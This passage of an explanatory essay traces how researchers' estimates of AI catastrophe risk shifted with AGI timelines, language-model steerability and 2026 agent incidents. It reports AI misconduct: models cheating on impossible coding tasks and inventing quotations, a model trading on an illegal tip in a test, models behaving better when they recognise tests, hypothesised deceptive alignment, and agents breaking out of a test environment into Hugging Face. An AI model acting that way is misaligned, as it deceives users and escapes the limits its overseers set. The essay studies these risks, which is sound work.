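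If AI were equally dangerous in both worlds, the 2% would imply only a 20% chance that the slow world would build AI like that of the rapid scenario by 2100, which seems low. If the chance were 60%, AI that arrived late would carry a risk of about 3.3%, a third of the risk in the rapid world. So the experts probably think that AI would be less dangerous if it arrived later. The calculation is rough because it combines medians and ignores disasters caused by weaker AI.

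Optimists and pessimists alike wrote that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a disaster was to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

The answers also limit how much a change in timelines could raise an estimate. An expert who shares the median view and considers only these two scenarios would raise their estimate for 2100 from 3.6% to 6% if their probability of rapid progress rose from 20% to 50%. Certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 10%. If that expert's estimate rose to 25%, they must have changed their mind about something besides the speed of progress.

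LEAP asked people to imagine two worlds, however, and did not observe anyone changing their mind. The worlds differ in how powerful AI is in 2030 as well as in how fast it got there, so lost preparation time cannot explain the whole fivefold gap. When LEAP first published its scenarios, a critic also complained that even the slow one came close to AGI. Respondents who read it that way would have been comparing two fast worlds, which would make the measured gap too small.

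### Groups whose dates moved

In the AI Impacts survey, the year by which researchers expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved about twelve years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but their median risk estimate did not change. By 2024 the date had moved another five years earlier, according to Portfolio, and the median answer to the general extinction question had doubled.

The general question has no end date, so the arrival effect should barely change the answers. The preparation effect should change them, and the larger loss of time should have raised the estimated risk more, but it didn't. Either most researchers do not connect the two questions, or they think a decade of extra preparation would make little difference, or the connection is too weak to move the median. The doubling in 2024 came from a small shift in the answers, so it is poor evidence that the shorter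 timeline raised anyone's estimate.

People who expect AGI sooner tend to give higher risk estimates. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the correlation between expected AGI date and estimated risk was −0.25, so the dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

Cotra reports a much closer relationship between how worried people are and how much, rather than when, they expect AI to speed up science and industry. She described it to 80,000 Hours as "a very strong correlation." By her account, people who want faster AI development expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. People who fear catastrophe expect AI to overturn society in five years, one year, or even a week, and would like to stretch that to ten years. The two camps may therefore disagree about policy partly because they forecast different outcomes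 if nobody intervenes.

Cotra was summarizing years of conversations, not reporting a measurement. But if she is right, it would explain why the date by which someone expects AGI predicts so little. Someone can expect AGI in 2030 and still think it will change the economy slowly, as several venture capitalists and technologists on a panel with her apparently did. Seven or eight of the panel's ten members thought AI would more likely than not be able to do everything humans can do by 2030, and eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over ten years.

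### People who published both numbers

Comparing a group's forecasts over time is a weak test of whether shorter timelines raised risk estimates, because the group's members change. A better test would follow individuals who repeatedly gave both a date for AGI and an estimate of the risk, but the public record contains many more dates than risk estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland have the fullest forecasting histories, which they compiled in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

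| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median year for AGI | Lifland's median year for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some of the older figures were for slightly different milestones. Kokotajlo's estimate changed most in 2020. His median was about 2050 at the start of the year, and in November he gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030.

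Lifland brought his median date forward by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025. In 2022 he said he had badly underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In 2026 he said his median had moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had discounted such people's views because he thought those drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates.

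The risk figures are much sparser. Lists of p(doom) put Lifland at 35% to 40%, but there are too few dated figures to track his estimate through those 29 years. Kokotajlo gave 70% to 80% in April 2025. He later told the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that there was a 70% chance of things going horribly wrong, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL. By November 2025 he had moved his AGI date two years later than it was in April. The 70% figure is consistent with either a small fall due to the later date or no change, because 70% was already in his range.

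Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate far more, from about 20% in 2021 to above 80% in December 2023. The arrival effect could explain this only if in 2021 he gave AGI less than a 25% chance of arriving in time, later became almost certain that it would, and thought all along that AGI was more than 80% likely to end in disaster. He more likely came to think AI itself was more dangerous, whether because less time remained or for some other reason.

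Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives both a timeline and risk estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, defining AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to cross the point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI from eliminating them, will want to do so. If those systems don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that humanity's potential will suffer permanently for another reason, such as dictatorship or nuclear war. The combined risk is 44%.

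Alexander's reasoning depends on whether AI that can solve the alignment problem comes before AI that can overpower people. That order could be the same in 2030 or 2050, so the 2034 date does not directly affect his reasoning. He thinks a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would lower p(doom) by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team rushed by its company. Time is only part of that difference, so on his view a delay of two or three years would probably lower p(doom) by much less than 20 points.

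### The dates that moved back in 2025

Several forecasters with short timelines lengthened them in 2025, which allows a test of whether longer timelines lowered estimates of catastrophe. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February, mainly because of a new analysis by Lifland and a colleague of what AI would still lack after mastering the benchmarks. By the end of the year his median was 2030. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2035, partly because of corrections to the group's forecasting model and partly because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

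News outlets reported the revised dates as a delay to a possible catastrophe. *The Guardian* wrote in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and eWeek titled its article *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. The AI Futures Project replied that several articles had compared the year it had earlier considered most likely, 2027, with a later median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so it moved by less than three years. The group did not give a new probability of catastrophe when it revised its dates.

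A later AGI date lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2030, because AGI is less likely to exist by then. It lowers the chance of catastrophe ever happening only if people use the extra years well. Kokotajlo's 70% is the only risk estimate here made after timelines lengthened, and it suggests a small fall at most.

In 2026 forecast dates began to move earlier again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its writer had raised the probability that AI would carry out all AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The main evidence was AI's performance on large software tasks whose results are easy to check. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described its own timelines as slightly shorter. Kokotajlo was struck by how closely three methods of forecasting automated coding agreed.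 They were based on how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue, and the length of tasks AI can complete.

That update also made a very fast takeoff (the period from automated coding to superintelligence) seem less likely. The group had been leaving out the time needed to train a new model before its improvements take effect, and the update included it. AGI now seemed slightly closer and the most dangerous stage slightly longer, so the overall effect on preparation could be positive or negative.

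The group also said that its dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it. Combining these dates with a conditional risk, as in the 2070 example, would therefore give too high an estimate for anyone who expects governments or companies to slow development.

### Why an early arrival might be safer

Some of the reasons for thinking that time matters, such as computing power, can also support an earlier AGI. Alexander says nobody knows whether progress will become explosive or fizzle out for lack of computing power when there is far more AI talent than there are chips to run its experiments. If a shortage of chips slows an explosion, AGI in 2030 would meet that limit sooner than AGI in 2045, when data centres would probably be much larger and one discovery could spread through far more hardware at once.

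An early AGI would also arrive in a world that relies less on AI. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will do half of knowledge work ten years after it becomes able to do most of it. Until then, people would still run most offices, factories and weapons, which could offer some protection. That protection may not last, because his median estimate for AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses is only four years after AGI.

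The effect of shorter timelines also depends on when safety research is most useful. Shah and Christiano expected researchers to learn from the failures of weaker systems, which they can do only once those systems exist. In the future Alexander considers most likely, AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers appear in the early 2030s and do much of the research. Researchers might then learn less in ten quiet years before such systems than in two years with them. Cotra sees a problem with companies' plans to rely more and more on AI for safety work. If people check everything it does, progress slows, but if they don't, they may be giving it the power to take over.

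Smaller accidents might also make people act. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before AI passes the point of no return, a "warning shot" will scare people as much as the September 11 attacks did. He is unsure because companies may keep their most capable systems away from anything important until those systems are clever enough to wait.

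All these arguments hold only if AGI arrives gradually as well as early. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2035 and takes three years to reach the point of no return, or arrives in 2030 and takes eight. Both paths reach it in 2038, but the second gives people five more years to study AGI and use its help. Someone who expected an early arrival to bring this extra time would have reason to lower their estimate on hearing that AGI had come early. If AGI arrived in 2030 and still took three years, people would have five fewer years before the point of no return and no extra time with AGI. Alexander puts the chance that the gap is shorter than three years at 25%, and shorter than ten at 50%.

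## Why some people lowered their estimates after language models proved steerable

Shah and Christiano had hoped that researchers would learn from weak AI systems what to fix before strong ones arrived. By 2023 anyone could try such a system, and it usually did what its users meant. Some people took this as a reason to think catastrophe less likely. Their argument depends on steerability, which is how reliably a trained model follows instructions and intended values in ordinary use.

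### How the argument works

Many older warnings described AI that obeys too literally. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the example of *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined someone asking a genie to move their mother away from the centre of a building, and the genie throwing her out of it. Both orders leave out things the speaker cares about, such as keeping the floor dry or the mother unhurt.

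Matthew Barnett, who often disputes arguments for AI risk, explained how language models bear on this fear in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023).

1. Human values are too complex for programmers to write down as a formula, so MIRI expected any goal they gave a powerful AI to be wrong somewhere.
2. MIRI's staff probably also expected AI to understand ordinary language only just before AGI, too late to help. In 2010 Yudkowsky applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".
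3. GPT-4 understands ordinary language well before AGI. It generally does what people intend, and it gives reasonable answers when they ask whether an outcome is good or bad.
4. Developers could soon use such answers as a working description of human values, about as accurate as an average person's judgment.
5. One of the difficulties behind MIRI's pessimism is therefore smaller than MIRI thought.

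Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted AI would handle language so well so early, and said this changed some of their models of AI.

How far the argument should lower an estimate depends on which risks the estimate includes. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 30% chance, with 20 percentage points from AI pursuing badly specified goals and 10 from AI that understands its instructions but pursues other goals. If good language models halve the first risk, the total falls to 20%. The argument gives no reason to lower a 30% estimate that comes entirely from the second risk.

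The idea is older than ChatGPT. Shah said in 2019 that he expected capable systems to use human concepts. In August 2020, John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gave about a 10% chance that ordinary AI development would produce aligned AI because a powerful system would learn human values simply by learning from data. That is a chance of success, so it doesn't belong in a list of catastrophe estimates.

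### Who lowered a number

The largest published reduction came from David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, who ran an AI safety research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic lowered one part of his estimate in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose gave a very low figure in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", according to Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). The last example is the September 2025 forum essay that favours a thousand years of AI development over ten.

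| Who | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | 40–50% | 5–8%, January 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI |
| Forum essay | About 5% | About 1%, September 2025 | P(doom), undefined |
| Hubinger | 5–10%, early 2024 | 1–5%, November 2025 | Catastrophe from one source of misalignment |
| Pope and Belrose | None | 1%, 2023 | Human extinction caused by AI |

Pope and Belrose belong in the table only as a contrast. There is no earlier figure from either of them, so their 1% may be what they had thought all along. Byrnes, who reports the figure, is much more pessimistic.

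The forum essay lowers its estimate of the risk, but mainly for reasons other than steerability. It says that training on text had aligned AI with human wishes far more than one might expect, yet it lists this under "uncertain risk" because training a model on one bad habit can make it misbehave in other ways. The considerations that it says clearly lowered the risk were about society and the market. AGI seemed further off, more companies were sharing the revenue, and the public was coming to dislike AI. The essay calls its figures "vibes" and was written in about half an hour. A commenter could not see how the listed considerations added up to a fall from 5% to 1%.

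Barnett gave no probability. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* in April 2024, he listed views that made him more optimistic than most people in effective altruism. One of his reasons for optimism is unrelated to steerability and is compatible with expecting alignment to fail. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he predicts that even AIs with goals unlike ours would seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, because cooperation would serve them better than force.

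### Dalrymple's reasons

Dalrymple explained his change of mind in a January 2026 dialogue with an interviewer called Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. Around 2012 he was not worried about AI because he thought minds in general tend towards valuing something like sophistication. He became worried when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, which suggested to him that a system could acquire dangerous strategic skill with no values beyond a narrow goal. First-hand reports of the match making someone more worried are rare, but he gave this one ten years later and without a numerical estimate.

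During 2025 Dalrymple concluded that language models were different from AlphaGo's successors, which started from nothing and learned only to win, because language models absorb the whole of human literature before anyone trains them to pursue goals. In his view, a model that starts from human writing already has a good idea of what goodness and wisdom are, and further training, including by other AI systems, will more likely than not improve that idea.

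Since GPT-2 he has questioned each new model to see whether it was becoming wise, and he was disappointed until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 in 2025, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He says this evidence is impossible to transfer to anyone else. It may explain why he revised his estimate, but it gives other people little reason to revise theirs. A model trained on human writing would probably give wise-sounding answers whether or not it would act wisely with real power.

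His optimism also relies on moral realism, the view that some things are good regardless of what anyone thinks. If so, capable minds that reflect on their values may all arrive at similar ones. Gabriel Alfour rejected the idea in a *Dialogue* with him the same month, arguing that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered a general notion of goodness, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar situations. If Alfour is right, good conduct in familiar situations is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do in unfamiliar ones.

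By mid-2026 Dalrymple had lowered his estimate slightly further, to "less than five percent". The Cognitive Revolution also gives his starting estimate in 2022 as seventy-something percent, whereas Transformer gives 40–50%. Both could be right if his estimate fell in stages. The higher figure comes from an introduction written by the AI model Fable 5, which Dalrymple had praised, so a figure from Dalrymple himself would be better.

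Dalrymple's remaining 5% includes the possibility that he is wrong about AI becoming wiser, along with engineered pandemics, a military first strike, a war between two strong coalitions, and competition for land between solar farms and food. It leaves out the gradual disempowerment of biological humans, which he considers "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad. Someone who shared all his forecasts but thought losing control was a disaster could therefore give an answer near 100% to the AI Impacts question, which includes disempowerment.

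Two nearly equal figures in Transformer's article also rest on different assumptions. Dalrymple's 5–8% assumes no further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments cooperated and safety research received far more money.

### Whether understanding was ever the doubtful step

According to Barnett's summary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger reply that they never doubted a clever AI would understand human values, but did doubt that anyone could make it care about them.

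The older texts he collected largely support them. Well before ChatGPT, MIRI's technical agenda said that a system able to work out what people intended would also have to be built to pursue those intentions. The agenda cited Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence for this point, and made the comparison with evolution and contraception that Carlsmith later used. In 2019, Hubinger and his colleagues wrote about systems that would behave well in training to protect goals that differed from the intended ones. Carlsmith's 2021 report centres on the same worry.

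But Barnett also shows that MIRI had expected specifying the goal to be hard in its own right. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting human preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In his 2017 talk he drew one arrow for choosing an AI's objective and another for getting the AI to pursue it, and said that most of the critical work lay in those two steps. Even Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" is consistent with this, because its AI follows the goal in its code exactly and ignores what the programmers meant, as in the *Fantasia* example.

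So MIRI's warning about motives predates GPT-4. The stronger claim, that specifying values was only ever a minor part of the problem, does not fit the older record well. In a later post, Soares said he had "long said" that most of the problem was directing a powerful AI at any goal at all. He may have thought so for years, but his 2017 talk gave little sign of it.

Others besides MIRI saw a difficulty here. Transformer describes a 2019 debate in which Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued about whether AI could ever understand human values. Anyone whose worry came from that doubt did have a reason to lower their estimate.

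Another objection is that an average person's judgment may be too poor a guide for a very powerful system, which would search an enormous range of possible futures for the one its judge scores highest. If the judge is reliable about ordinary situations but wrong about a few bizarre ones, a strong enough search will tend to find the bizarre ones. A weak system wouldn't search far enough to reveal the flaw. Barnett replied that it is unreasonable to demand better than human judgment, and that Yudkowsky's own essay about the genie had treated a person's judgments as the target. This is a fair point about what MIRI used to ask for, but it doesn't settle whether human-level judgment would be good enough.

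### What good behaviour by weaker systems can show

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, made the boldest case for relying on present models in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). He gave no probability but said current tools would probably be enough.

In one of Garriga-Alonso's examples, a language model plays a stock trader in a test. Colleagues tell it that the firm is counting on it and pass on an illegal tip, and it trades on the tip. Garriga-Alonso thought the model had simply inferred what its managers wanted. When the testers told it plainly not to do such things, the rate of illegal trades fell to nearly 0%, and when they encouraged it, the rate rose to nearly 100%. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the share of cases in which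 it lied fell from 25% to 5%.

His best argument was that nobody had seen models plan to take over the world in the written reasoning they produce before they answer, even though they were not yet clever enough to hide their plans there. If a desire for power came with general ability, he would have expected some clumsy early signs of it.

Commenters replied with examples of models misbehaving. One said Anthropic's own report on its model Opus 4.5 showed it cheating on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when the instructions asked it to say that a task was impossible. Another described ChatGPT inventing quotations from a document it could not read, in just the form that would please him. Garriga-Alonso tried the same request, found that the paid version had produced a quotation from memory, and called it "a bit of an update". This kind of cheating is far from a plan to seize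 power, but it does show a model doing what looks good to its users instead of what they asked, which is how Carlsmith thought deception might begin.

Hubinger accepts much of the good news. He thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", and would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over a typical human's. He remains very worried because the difficulties he always expected to be hardest have barely appeared yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he discusses three ways a model's goals could go wrong, to which he had given probabilities in early 2024.

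| Source of the problem | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model to predict text | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Later training that favours a bad "persona", or character | 10–15% | Researchers have met only the easy version |
| Training on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and mostly yet to come |

He lowered his figure for text prediction because very large models trained this way have kept behaving as predictors, without goals of their own. He had expected this since early 2023, so he lowered the figure only a little.

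The bad personas found so far are easy to catch because they write out their schemes openly and resemble science fiction villains. Hubinger expects that to change as models improve. Any model can try to act as it predicts a real superintelligence would, but a weak model does this badly, so training rewards other characters. A stronger model would do it well, and training could then favour a character that is much better at hiding its aims.

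Hubinger's greatest worry is about training for tasks such as running a company for years. Success at such tasks depends on gathering money and influence, so training would reward the behaviour people fear. A system with long-term goals would also have a reason to act as its trainers wish, so that they don't change its goals. Once it did that perfectly, training on results could no longer correct it. Hubinger thinks companies have done little training of this kind so far but are moving towards it.

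The revision lowers the smallest of his three figures by four or five points and leaves the other two unchanged, so it is consistent with the warning about extinction he gave in September 2026.

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, drew a more hopeful conclusion from much the same evidence. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. He had already argued for optimism in 2022, and in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours he said alignment research was "pretty likely" to work. He did not attach a probability of catastrophe to these statements.

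He changed direction within 2025. Early that year, the first models trained heavily by trial and error cheated on tests and lied, and he wrote an internal memo about his fears. Later models behaved much better on Anthropic's test, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into misconduct and another judges the transcript. Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much more aligned by this measure than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, improved further. Some fairly simple additions to the training data had cut one type of serious misconduct to "essentially 0".

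Models may behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. Leike says that Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 better at noticing tests, and that the model then misbehaved less. This is some reassurance, but the claim comes from the company that sells the model, and Leike does not vouch for other companies' models.

Leike agrees with Hubinger that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. They differ mostly over how much it will help to build a trustworthy AI that is as good as people at alignment research, then let it work out how to align superintelligence. Leike thinks this is all people need to do. Hubinger supports the plan but thinks the hard problems may arrive while the research still needs a lot of human work, or may have to be solved before anyone can trust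 the AI researcher. A commenter on Leike's post added that human scientists catch one another's mistakes because they make different ones, whereas thousands of copies of one model could all make the same mistake.

Whether steerability should change someone's estimate also depends on what they expected. In *genericmodel's Shortform*, a commenter argues that training on human feedback was always likely to work for quite a while, so its continued success should change estimates only slightly. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* (2026), which tries to make the best case for the new optimism, admits that most of the trust in current models comes from knowing that they could not seize power if they tried.

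People who accept that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from text do not necessarily give lower estimates. Dario Amodei accepts this, yet the publication Transformer still puts his estimate at 25%. In March 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* gave a possible reason. More capable models are better aligned by several measures, but they also raise the stakes, and alignment has not improved enough to keep up.

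Leike and Garriga-Alonso both wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so their optimism takes no account of it.

### Why reductions are rarer in print

Published reductions are few compared with the increases by Carlsmith, Hinton, Bengio and Hendrycks. This may be partly because people who stop worrying also stop writing about the subject. Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and he wrote that other problems, including farm animals and the welfare of digital minds, deserve attention instead. He explained his decision publicly, but someone else could move to another cause without mentioning p(doom) again. Surveys of safety researchers would then miss the people who had become least worried, which is another composition effect.

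Low estimates also have little room to fall. Someone who goes from 1% to 0.5% has halved their estimate, but few people would publish a change that small.

Social pressure may also matter. Garriga-Alonso wrote that people working on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger. Vals introduced the interview with Dalrymple by asking people to show the same courage in expressing optimism about AI that their forum, LessWrong, asks of those who warn of danger. Neither remark proves that anyone has kept optimistic views to themselves. Inside AI companies, the pressure may instead favor optimism. Leike's optimism was easy to find, but he gave no numerical estimate.

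Good behaviour by AI also builds up over thousands of uneventful conversations, none of which prompts anyone to announce a new estimate, whereas a break-in by AI agents happens on a particular day and makes people reconsider. People who lower their estimates often mention it in passing. Hubinger's lower figure is deep inside a post whose title says alignment remains unsolved, and one commenter in the debate over alignment optimism mentioned a fall from about 10% to below 5% in parentheses. By contrast, a writer whose estimate rose from 3.38% in 2026 put the new figure in the title, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*.

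Reported reductions may also be rare because few people have lowered their estimates. The AI Impacts survey avoids most of these filters because it includes researchers who would never publish an estimate. Its median stayed level through 2023 and then rose, so a large unreported fall in estimates among machine-learning researchers before December 2024 is unlikely. Dalrymple and the forum essay's writer announced their reductions later, in a period no published survey wave covers.

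## How autonomous agents changed estimates in 2025 and 2026

Most of the good behaviour that persuaded people to lower their estimates came from models that were answering questions or taking short tests. From 2025, companies used the new reasoning models to build agents that browse the internet and run code for hours at a time. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* points out that such an agent has many more chances than a chatbot to do something its makers did not foresee. If a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still has to act on it, whereas an agent acts by itself.

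Agents also began to do some of the research that produces new AI. In August 2026 Anthropic still rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as low, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay described by Financial Express that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help. Outsiders cannot easily check internal results, so these statements mainly show what the companies believed.

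Then agents went beyond their instructions on real computers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it thought was isolated. Agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Anthropic and Meta acknowledged within weeks that their own AI tools had carried out hacks. Much of the earlier evidence of misconduct came from simulations, such as the one in which a model traded on an illegal tip. People could argue that the model was playing along with a story, but that is harder to argue about a break-in at a real company.

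### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and within days several well-known researchers publicly agreed with his warning. The table compares each person's statement with any earlier ones. It includes Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who spoke in October.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Earlier figure | Most likely reading |
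|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | No number | AI "could kill us all" | End of the decade | None known | First statement |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 35–50% for catastrophe, 2024 (sum of three figures) | First figure for this outcome |
| Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10–20% within thirty years, 2024 | Shorter horizon |
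| Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | 22% for AI takeover, 2023 | Shorter horizon, no number |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies | None | 10–90% | Same view, restated |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None known | None known | First figure |
| Turner | One in three | AI kills humanity without instructions to do so | Ten years | 25%, August 2026 | Possible revision |

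Coxon gave no probability, but wrote that his colleagues who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported this claim and added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Senior staff may know more about unreleased systems, but many also joined early because they were already worried, so their concern isn't necessarily a response to the newest systems.

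Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His earlier figures, for catastrophe from three sources of misalignment, add up to 35–50% if the sources don't overlap, but they had no end date and covered more than extinction. The two estimates are compatible, and "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 40%, so the figures don't show whether his estimate rose. In a follow-up he said his worry was superintelligence from recursive self-improvement, which was "happening faster than we thought". Faster self-improvement is a reason to expect the danger sooner, which would raise a ten-year estimate much more than one without an end date.

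A presenter on the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he shared the view that AI was more than 10% likely to wipe out humanity in the next ten years. Hinton said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Because the presenter supplied both the figure and the ten-year period, Hinton's answer is a weaker claim than an estimate of his own would be.

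If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's earlier estimate of 10–20% over thirty years would be equivalent to 3.5–7% over ten, so his newer estimate of 10% by 2036 would be an increase. But he may think that most of the danger falls in the next decade, when AI first overtakes people. In that case the two estimates are consistent, and he need not have changed his mind. He justified the newer estimate by saying that people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than them, an argument he had been making since 2023, and listed viruses and cyberattacks as possible methods.

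Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He gave no percentage, so the statement can't be compared directly with his 2023 figures. Axios quotes a second statement, in which he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and says most people could then die.

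The second statement assumes that alignment does not improve, so it is less alarming than it sounds next to his old 22%. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one, and he thought most people would die in about half of all takeovers. That condition differs from the one in the September statement, but the statement is close to what he believed three years earlier. The "very near term" is new, since his 2023 figures counted from whenever powerful AI arrived.

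Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave the highest estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and says that actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He does not say when the deaths would occur, so the 50% is not an estimate of the chance of dying within ten years.

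Irving had explained his 50% in September. The news site Glavred, relaying the *Express*, reports that a few years earlier he had settled on "10–90%" because he did not feel able to be more precise within that range. He later decided that it was honest to take the middle, which is 50% whether one averages the probabilities or the logarithms of the odds, because the range is symmetrical. Although the figure is new, it reflects a belief he has held for several years. He does not expect it to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before the question is settled.

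Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his figure of at least 10% in the interviews that Palisade Research published that month. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he had said that real examples of the problems safety researchers had predicted were starting to appear, and that he did not think "it's completely doomed". He was discussing whether researchers could become confident that a system was safe, so this was not an estimate of extinction risk.

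Turner's case looks most like a real increase, though his two estimates may be consistent. In August he debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI risk, in an episode titled *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. By October he put the chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years at one in three, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. A higher probability for a narrower outcome normally means that someone has become more worried. But he said the later figure applied "if we keep creating AI the way we are doing", and added that it depended on what people did next. If he thought there was a 75% chance of carrying on that way, and no danger otherwise, his overall estimate would still be 25%.

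Turner tied his warning more closely to agents than the others did. He compared them to gig workers who complete a task in ways the customer may not intend. He also said a researcher at a leading laboratory had told him that people there no longer checked AI-generated work themselves and had built a second AI system to monitor the first. Yet he had left Google DeepMind over a military contract, and in August he still thought technical alignment research was going better than expected.

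Other people joined the debate without giving a probability. Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind in July, wrote that "we might be running out of time", but that people could still navigate AI safely if companies coordinated (Abraham and Kalia, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'*). The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in October that until recently he had worried more about climate change than about AI (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). He had agreed to advise a new institute on mathematics and AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He also pointed out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation, so people can have reason to work on the problem before settling on an estimate.

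Few of these people gave the July break-ins as a reason for greater alarm. Hubinger and Christiano stressed self-improvement, and Irving stressed how slowly safety research was moving compared with AI. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, Coxon did cite the Hugging Face incident, but as a "warning shot" that made him more hopeful that American laboratories would agree to coordinate. He still thought the world was not on track to prevent a global race.

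### An itemised rise from 3.38% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, a writer in Washington, D.C., published the most detailed account of a revision in this period. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, June 2025), he assigned probabilities to eleven claims that Shapira had collected, each of which, if true, would be a reason not to expect doom. He combined these into an "inside view", his estimate before considering what other people thought, and then reduced that number sharply. He later edited the post's headline figure to 3.38%, and in August 2026 he repeated the exercise and got 17.42%.

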